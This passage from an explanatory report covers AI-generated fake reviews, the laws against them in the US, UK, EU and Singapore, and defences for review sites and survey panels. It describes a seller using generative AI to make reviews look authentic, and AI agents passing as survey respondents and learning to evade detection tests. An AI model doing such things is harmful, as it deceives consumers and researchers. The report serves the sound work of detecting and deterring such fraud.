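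The maximum fine is $53,088 per violation. The FTC set this figure in January 2025, and it still applies because the government cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment for all agencies after a funding lapse left a gap in the price data (FCC, 2026). If a court counted each of 40 fake reviews as a violation, the maximum would be about $2.1 million. A seller who expected to gain $1,460 from the reviews, as in the earlier example, would be better off staying honest if the chance of such a fine were greater than about one in 1,450.

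### Few cases so far

The actual chance may be lower than that for most sellers. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against the company Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims. The FTC also sent ten warning letters that month.

Two more cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC charged TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. The complaint says that TruHeight's employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that the company gave customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews. It also describes fake social media profiles, run by bots, that posted software-generated comments on TruHeight's pages, which is the only part of the case that resembles synthetic feedback.

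TruHeight agreed to a $4 million judgment, but the FTC suspended part of it because the company and its owners could not pay. The money is compensation for customers, not a fine. Ferguson (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the settlement would obtain everything the respondents could pay. Sellers with few assets may therefore have much less to fear than the maximum penalty suggests.

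In May the Department of Justice and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians (Inside Privacy, a legal blog). They are seeking civil penalties under the rule, and Minnesota filed a similar lawsuit at the same time (LexBlog, 2026).

In the largest recent settlement, Shein, an online clothing retailer, agreed in November to pay $100 million over several allegations, including misleading customers about reviews, shipping times and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews. But the payment is compensation for all the allegations, and Shein did not admit liability, so the sum is a poor guide to what a company would pay for breaking the review rule alone.

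Trustpilot alone removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, but there have been only a handful of federal cases in two years. So few cases can deter sellers only if sellers greatly overestimate their chance of facing one.

### Is the maker of a writing tool liable?

The FTC could reach more fake reviews at once by acting against the companies that supply the text. It tried this in September 2024 with Rytr, whose AI writing service had more than 40 functions for writing things such as job descriptions, song lyrics and reviews. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited reviews by entering a product title or a few keywords.

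The complaint relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive the public. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that sold falsely labelled garments to shops. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not.

The FTC's majority argued that the reviews Rytr generated contained specific, often important details unrelated to what the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if anyone posted them. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The majority concluded that the function had little or no legitimate use, and the FTC also called it an unfair practice likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order, approved by three votes to two in December 2024, barred it from selling any service dedicated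 to or promoted as generating reviews.

Ferguson (2024), one of the two dissenters, accepted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a company may not sell a product whose only reasonable use is deception, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. But he argued that a customer could use Rytr's tool for a first draft, delete whatever was wrong and post an honest review. If a possible bad use were enough to make a company liable, he wrote, the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 although people could use it to infringe copyright.

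Ferguson argued that the supplier of a product with both good and bad uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. He pointed out that the complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr had generated.

Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopts most of his reasoning. It also cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC said it would still pursue those who use AI to break the law.

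The reversal reflected a disagreement about what the same records proved, not new facts about Rytr. A customer who knows what happened has little use for invented details, and nobody has thousands of honest experiences to review, so the records suggest that at least some subscribers were faking reviews. They are weaker evidence that Rytr knew, since the complaint did not allege that Rytr had looked into what those subscribers did with the text. A rule based on knowledge protects general chatbots, but it also rewards a company for not looking at its own logs, unless courts read "reason to know" strictly.

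No court has ruled on the question, so a future commission could return to the majority's view. For now, the FTC is unlikely to act against the maker of a general writing tool, but a company that helps customers post reviews it knows are fake could still be liable.

### A provider that did know

On 30 September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator announced action against Julian Tung Yan Kai, who had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). His clients included funeral services, hair studios and restaurants, and packages cost $139 to $219.

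Tung used generative AI to vary the style of the reviews, add local details and introduce small imperfections. His dashboard drew on a client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews to write new ones with relevant details. Some reviews described initial doubts before a good experience, to seem more authentic. Clients could edit the text, and people recruited through the messaging app Telegram posted it for payment. If a platform removed reviews, Tung offered to replace them, up to 30% of the number purchased.

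This is much better evidence of real AI-generated fake reviews than a detector's estimate, because Tung admitted generating the content and 45 businesses admitted buying reviews from him. The problem in Rytr doesn't arise here either, since Tung recruited and paid the reviewers himself and must have known the reviews were fake.

The consequences were mild, and AsiaOne reports no fines. Tung promised to stop and must publish an apology on his company's website for six months. The 45 businesses must find and remove their fake reviews and display apologies online and at their premises. Two other businesses refused the regulator's terms and remain under investigation, and a second phase will cover the remaining clients. Still, a notice at the door for six months may cost a restaurant more than a small fine would, and investigating one provider exposed dozens of buyers whom the regulator might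 never have found individually.

### What platforms must do

American law places few obligations on sites that host fake reviews. The FTC's ban on buying fake reviews does not apply to a business that merely hosts reviews, but a platform can still be liable for its own false statements. In November 2024 the FTC charged Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, with falsely claiming that its ratings came from customers who had experienced the product.

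Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act goes further. Since April 2025 it has banned fake reviews, services that facilitate them, and publishing reviews without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. A platform can therefore break the law without writing or buying a review. The ban on services that facilitate fake reviews might also apply to a review generator like Rytr's more easily than the FTC Act does, though much would depend on how the seller promoted it.

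The European Union's rules, which have applied since May 2022, depend more on what a business tells consumers. A business that shows reviews must say whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. If it claims they do, it must take reasonable and proportionate steps to verify this. A site that admits it checks nothing could meet both of these duties, but would probably not meet the British one.

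| | Duty of a site that hosts reviews | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not to misrepresent the reviews it shows | $53,088 per violation |
| United Kingdom | To take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is more |
| European Union | To disclose its checks, and to carry them out if it claims reviews are genuine | Set by each country, but at least 4% of turnover there in coordinated cross-border cases |

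The CMA can impose its fines without going to court. It has opened several investigations into some of the largest companies, according to Osborne. In 2025, Google and Amazon formally committed to the CMA that they would do more against fake reviews, after investigations that began under the older law. In the EU, national authorities do most of the enforcement. For example, Italy fined Trustpilot.

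### Which synthetic feedback do these laws reach?

Legislators wrote these laws for shoppers who read reviews. They fit other kinds of feedback on AI products less well.

| Case | Do consumer-review laws apply? | Other law that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| False review of an AI app | Yes, if a business is behind it | General bans on deceptive trading |
| Rigged vote on a model leaderboard | Uncertain | Deceptive advertising, fraud or market manipulation |
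| Survey completed by an AI agent | Almost certainly not | Fraud, mainly for companies that sell the data |
| False thumbs-up clicks | Almost certainly not | Contract or computer-misuse law |

The American rule on fake reviews applies to any product or service, so it covers false reviews of AI apps, even free ones. Its provision on buying fake reviews covers only reviews of the buyer's own products, but a developer who pays for one-star reviews of a competitor breaks a separate ban on paying for a particular opinion. A developer who writes the fake reviews breaks the ban on creating them. That ban applies only to businesses, so it does not cover a private person who invents a bad experience out of spite.

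Fake-review laws are hardest to apply to leaderboard votes. The American rule defines a review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, published on a site that receives and displays such evaluations. A vote on Arena is an evaluation, but the voter does not know which products are being compared, and the leaderboard shows a combined score instead of individual votes. A court could decide either way on whether such a vote is a review. If a developer rigged the votes and then advertised its first-place ranking, the FTC would have a simpler case under the general ban on deceptive claims.

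Someone who rigs the vote to win a bet could be committing wire fraud, the US crime of using electronic communications to obtain money by deception, because the false votes would be part of a scheme to take money from other bettors. Federal law also bans manipulation in regulated derivatives markets such as Kalshi's. An enthusiast who rigs votes for a favourite model and gains nothing may have broken only the site's terms.

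Survey answers normally go to a client rather than a review site, so the review rule does not apply unless a company turns them into testimonials. Prosecutors have used fraud law instead. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a grand jury in New Hampshire had indicted eight people connected with the survey companies Op4G and Slice for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. They allegedly billed clients about $10 million for fraudulent market research data, with paid recruits posing as genuine respondents. The defendants allegedly lied about who had answered, so prosecutors should be able to use the same theory against a company that sold a model's answers as those of real people.

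A panel member who lets an AI agent finish a $2.50 survey is much less likely to be taken to court. If the member promised not to use AI, accepting the payment could technically be fraud, but a prosecutor would have to prove intent over a trivial sum. The panel company can instead refuse to pay or close the account. Without such a promise, it is unclear whether the member made a false statement.

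False thumbs-up clicks are also outside the review laws, because the developer collects them privately instead of publishing them as reviews. An attacker who uses them to poison a model probably breaks the product's terms of use, but the developer would have to identify the attacker and prove a loss. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional damage to a computer system without authorisation, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data. It is unsettled whether a dishonest click counts as unauthorised damage, because the developer invited every user to press the button. The case would be clearer if the attacker had used stolen accounts.

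## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

AI can write the text of a fake review for almost no money, so a site that wants to deter fakes has to make them more expensive for sellers in other ways. It can require a purchase, make accounts harder to get, or calculate ratings so that each fake review changes them less. All of these measures also burden honest users in some way.

### Proof of purchase or use

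At the illustrative prices used earlier, 40 fake reviews cost a seller $40 on an open site and $920 on a marketplace that requires a purchase. But a strict purchase requirement also stops honest people from reviewing a product they received as a gift or bought elsewhere.

A site can instead accept all reviews and label those from confirmed buyers. Kokkodis, Lappas and Kane (2022) studied the effect of introducing this option, using 336,043 book reviews, in *Optional purchase verification in e‐commerce platforms*. Fake reviews became less common, and because most had been positive, ratings fell and became more representative. Reviews also became longer and more helpful. Posting a fake review without the label was still free, so the deterrent must have been indirect. Perhaps an unlabelled positive review looked suspicious next to labelled ones.

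Buyers usually expected to like the product, so they are not typical of everyone who considers it. *What Happens When Platforms Disclose the Purchase History Associated with Product Reviews?* (2026) proposes that labelling a review as coming from a buyer makes it more credible but also makes readers worry about this bias. If a company tried a security scanner for free and rejected it, its review would get no label, although its opinion might be especially useful to potential buyers.

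Many AI products are free, so their developers would have to ask for proof of use instead of proof of purchase. An app store could accept ratings only from accounts that have used an app on ten different days. This would delay an attacker, though an AI agent could use the app from many accounts at once. The rule would also exclude people who gave up after one bad session.

### Accounts that are expensive to lose

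Survey companies can make it hard to replace a banned account. According to Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), its members need a US mobile number from a paid carrier and personal details that match public records, such as the voter file. Verasight also checks their location, compares their answers over weeks and months, and limits how many surveys they take.

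Suppose a survey pays $1.50 and an agent costs $0.05 to run. The company catches the agent in 5% of surveys, and when it does, it withholds payment for that survey and closes the account. An account then lasts 20 surveys on average and makes a profit of $27.50. If a replacement account costs $50, the fraud loses money. If the company catches the agent in only 1% of surveys, the account lasts 100 surveys on average and makes more than $140, though a limit of five surveys a week would spread this over 20 weeks.

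Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, makes a similar argument for well-run platforms, including Prolific, where he works. He says survey fraud is profitable only at scale, and platforms prevent that scale by allowing one account per person and limiting the supply of surveys. This is convincing for bot farms but less so for a tired member, who already has an account. Verasight claims nobody would gain from running a sophisticated agent on its panel, yet tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that about 6% of its respondents used AI.

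In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific also promises researchers twice their money back for any AI agent that its checks miss. But the terms cover only submissions that Prolific's own checker flags, so researchers get no refund for an agent that the checker overlooks. The refund comes as credit, and only if the researcher has switched the checker on. The guarantee gives Prolific a reason to keep obvious agents out, but a more sensitive checker would also cost the company more in refunds.

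### Proving to be one person without giving a name

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove to be a real person without revealing anything else. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out how such a system could work:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government agency. The issuer relies on evidence with an offline component, such as a visit or a passport, and checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
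2. The person stores the credential on a phone or another device.
3. When a review site asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the credential is valid without revealing the credential or its holder.
4. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym. The person has the same pseudonym on every visit, so the site can refuse them a second account. They have a different one on every other site, so companies can't use the credential to link their accounts, even with the issuer's help.
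5. The credential expires, or the person has to confirm it from time to time, which limits how long a thief or a buyer can use it.

Adler and colleagues prefer a system with several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over its users. If a site accepted three issuers, each person could open at most three accounts, and a seller who wanted 40 fake reviews from separate accounts would need at least 14 real people.

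The credential can't show who or what wrote an answer. The store manager in the essay *Who Answered This Survey?* could prove that he is a person and then let his agent finish the questionnaire. Personhood credentials therefore limit fake respondents but don't stop real ones from delegating their answers. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them to AI, if a service doesn't limit how often people can use a credential. A service that bans delegation would still need other ways to detect it, such as looking for accounts that are active at all hours.

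A site could also let people declare their agents. In March 2026 World, an identity company associated with Sam Altman, released a tool that lets people attach their verified World ID to an AI agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). A site could then accept feedback from agents but count all of one person's agents as one respondent. This gets harder when one agent passes the task to another, because *AI Identity* (2026) finds no standard in use for verifying such handoffs.

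A survey that required a World ID would currently reach a small and probably unusual group. World says it has verified nearly 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, and *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. More people may join as more services ask users to prove they are human. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has launched tools for banks.

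### Averages that resist extreme answers

Analysts can limit the effect of synthetic answers, without identifying them, by using the median or a trimmed mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest.

Suppose a developer asks users how many harmless requests a filter blocked last week. Among real users, 10% say none, 20% say one, 40% say two, 20% say three and 10% say four. Every synthetic answer is 50. The trimmed mean in the table excludes the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of answers.

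| | No synthetic answers | 5% synthetic | 20% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean fails even when only 5% of answers are synthetic, because it includes every extreme answer at full weight. The trimmed mean removes the top 10% of answers, so it works as long as the synthetic ones all fall within that 10%. When 20% of answers are synthetic, half of them remain after trimming.

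The median stays within the range of genuine answers as long as fewer than half the answers are synthetic, but it can still move. If a share ε of the answers is synthetic and all of those are high, the median of the pool is the genuine answer a fraction 0.5/(1 − ε) of the way up the genuine ranking. When 20% of the answers are synthetic, that is 62.5% of the way up instead of 50%. The median does not change in the example because the users at both positions answered two.

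These methods do little to protect star ratings, because a fake five-star rating is identical to a real one. Suppose 40% of real users give a product five stars, 28% give four, 14% three, 8% two and 10% one, for a mean of 3.8. If fake five-star ratings then make up 20% of the pool, the mean rises by 0.24 to 4.04. The trimmed mean rises slightly more, from 4.00 to about 4.28, and the median rises from four stars to five.

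The median and the trimmed mean can also hide rare but serious faults. If the filter really blocked 50 harmless requests for 4% of users, both would barely reflect the problem. A developer of a safety tool should therefore investigate extreme answers, even when leaving them out of the average.

### Giving older accounts more weight

A site can also count ratings from established accounts more heavily. Suppose a product has 200 ratings from established accounts, averaging 3.8 stars, and a seller adds 40 fake five-star ratings from new accounts. The simple average rises to 4.0. If each new account counts a fifth as much as an established one, the average rises to 3.85.

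This protection also gives less weight to honest ratings from new customers. Suppose the 40 new ratings are instead honest and average two stars because a recent update broke the product. The simple average falls to 3.5, but the weighted average falls only to 3.73, so shoppers see less than a quarter of the drop. An attacker may also be able to buy established accounts, as Litman found with MTurk workers' identification numbers.

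Amazon says that when it calculates star ratings, it considers whether a reviewer bought the product and gives newer reviews more weight. Favouring newer reviews would reveal a bad update sooner, but it could also increase the effect of a sudden burst of fake ones.

### Changing the tests and looking for repeated answers

Tchernichovski and Jacoby argue that people who run AI agents can learn which behaviours to suppress from every published set of tests for detecting AI. Detection can speed up this process, because it removes the agents that fail and leaves those that current tests miss. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests, because the only agent that always escaped detection in their study was the one whose designer knew the tests.

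Tchernichovski and Jacoby object that this is hard for scientists, who rely on shared methods that others can repeat. Researchers could partly solve the problem by publishing the kind of test in advance and the exact questions only after collecting the data. They would still have to try each new test on verified people, because some tests flag more humans than agents.

Using several different tests also helps. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that hidden form fields catch agents that read a page's code but miss those that work from screenshots. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect that agents will eventually imitate human typing, and suggest relying more on physical signals, such as eye movements recorded by a camera. These signals can also be faked, but they expect faking them to remain expensive.

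Growing similarity among answers can be a warning sign of agents, even when each agent passes every individual test. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that many agents are nearly identical copies, so the answers in a dataset become more alike as the agents' share grows.

As a model writes more of the answers, the average similarity between them rises slowly at first, because a model that writes 5% of the answers accounts for both answers in only about 0.25% of pairs. Counting near-duplicates is more sensitive. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pairs of human answers are nearly identical, compared with 1 in 10 pairs of model answers. A thousand human answers would contain about 50 nearly identical pairs. If the model wrote 50 of the thousand, there would be about 170.

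Real customers can also cause a rise in similar answers. Hundreds may write almost the same complaint after an outage, and those who polish their comments with the same chatbot may sound alike. A rise is therefore a reason to investigate the dataset, but not to delete every similar answer. A dataset without one may still contain synthetic reviews, since a seller can ask a model for varied reviews.

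### Surveillance, exclusion and higher costs

Tchernichovski and Jacoby think any increase in verification also increases surveillance. They expect undocumented workers, political minorities and people outside rich Western countries to be among those most likely to refuse biometric checks. Online research was especially valuable for reaching these groups, so strict verification could bring back a bias that online research had helped to remove.

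Identity checks exclude users who refuse them, and the resulting bias can be larger than the bias the checks prevent. Suppose 20% of a companion app's users would refuse an identity check, and half of those users have had a harmful conversation, compared with 20% of the other users. The true share across all users is 26%. A survey with the check would give 20%. A survey without it would give 24.7% if 5% of the answers were synthetic and reported no harm.

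Some people can't take part. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identification document. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics, and readers might then dismiss what the critics write as the work of bots. Even a well-designed credential may discourage honest criticism if people wrongly believe it reveals their names.

Less intrusive checks also have drawbacks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that blocking copy and paste may make a survey harder for people who use assistive technology. It recommends that researchers collect as little behavioural data as possible, keep it separate from other user data, and ideally process it immediately without storing it for long.

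Zhang and colleagues warn that keeping online data valid may make research more expensive. But a small verified sample can be cheaper than a large unverified one of similar accuracy. In the earlier example with 5% synthetic five-star ratings, 100,000 ratings were only as accurate as 398 honest ones. If an unverified rating costs $1 and a verified one costs $20, the 100,000 unverified ratings cost $100,000 and 398 verified ones cost about $8,000.

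### Checks that do not depend on users' opinions

Developers can compare complaints with usage logs. If 500 accounts complain that a filter blocks harmless requests, the developer can check how often it blocked requests from those accounts. An attacker can use agents to create false activity, though this costs more than writing a complaint. Logs can also contain very private information, particularly those of a companion app.

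Measured outcomes are harder to fake than user feedback. A company can judge a security scanner partly by how many serious flaws other people later find in software that the scanner passed. This takes time, and a low count could also mean that nobody looked for flaws.

Experts can test a safety tool directly. In the earlier example, parents' honest ratings seemed to favour a filter that missed half of all harmful pages over one that missed a tenth. If experts tried both filters on 200 harmful pages, they would expect the better filter to block about 180 and the other about 100, a difference far too large to be chance. They would also need harmless pages to measure false alarms. The experts should keep some of the test pages secret, because a developer who knows the pages can tune a filter to them. The developer would still need to ask users whether families find the filter tolerable, which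 this test would not measure.

### Correcting a large sample with a small verified one

Suppose 10,000 unverified people give a safety tool an average of 4.1 stars, while 400 verified users average 3.8. The estimated bias is 0.3 stars, and subtracting it from 4.1 gives the verified average again. The large sample therefore adds nothing to the overall rating.

The large unverified sample becomes useful when the developer wants results for smaller groups. Suppose the tool works in ten languages, with 1,000 unverified and 40 verified ratings for each. The unverified Spanish ratings average 3.9, which the correction lowers to 3.6. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the corrected average has a margin of error of about 0.14 stars, compared with about 0.37 for the 40 verified Spanish ratings alone.

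This improvement depends on the bias being the same in every language. If a seller had bought fake reviews only in Spanish, the correction there would be too small. The developer can roughly check this by comparing the corrected figure with the 40 verified Spanish ratings. If those average 3.0 instead of 3.6, the assumption is probably wrong.

The verified people must also resemble the people whose opinions the developer wants. Even without the suspected AI answers, MTurk respondents in the study by Zhang and colleagues rated the use of AI in surveys about 0.37 points more ethical than people tested in person did. The true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9, so this difference could be due to chance. If MTurk workers are more tolerant of AI, subtracting the original gap of 1.47 points would remove some of their genuine opinion.

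### What a published evaluation should disclose

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* proposes that journals require at least basic checks for AI. Authors would also have to state their rules for excluding suspected bots and describe any other defences. The article recommends minimum safeguards rather than a fixed list of methods because the field changes quickly.

Evaluations of AI products could follow the same approach. They should state:

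- who could give feedback, how the evaluators recruited them and what they received for it
- whether anyone checked identity, purchase or use, and how many times one person could answer
- whether the instructions allowed help from AI
- what kinds of AI tests the evaluators used, and how often verified people failed them
- how many answers they removed, with the main result before and after
- who paid for the evaluation and who sells the products or detectors involved

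Cleaning the data can make an estimate worse, as it did in Mercer's election survey, so the result before cleaning matters. Evaluators can keep a test's exact wording private until they finish collecting data.

Evaluators should also state how much synthetic feedback it would take to change their conclusion. Suppose 72% of responses favour a new version of a filter, and at most 5% of responses are synthetic. Before allowing for sampling error, between 70.5% and 75.8% of real users prefer the new version, so the conclusion holds. If only 51.5% of responses favour it, the same 5% limit gives a range of 48.9% to 54.2%, and evaluators should not name a winner.
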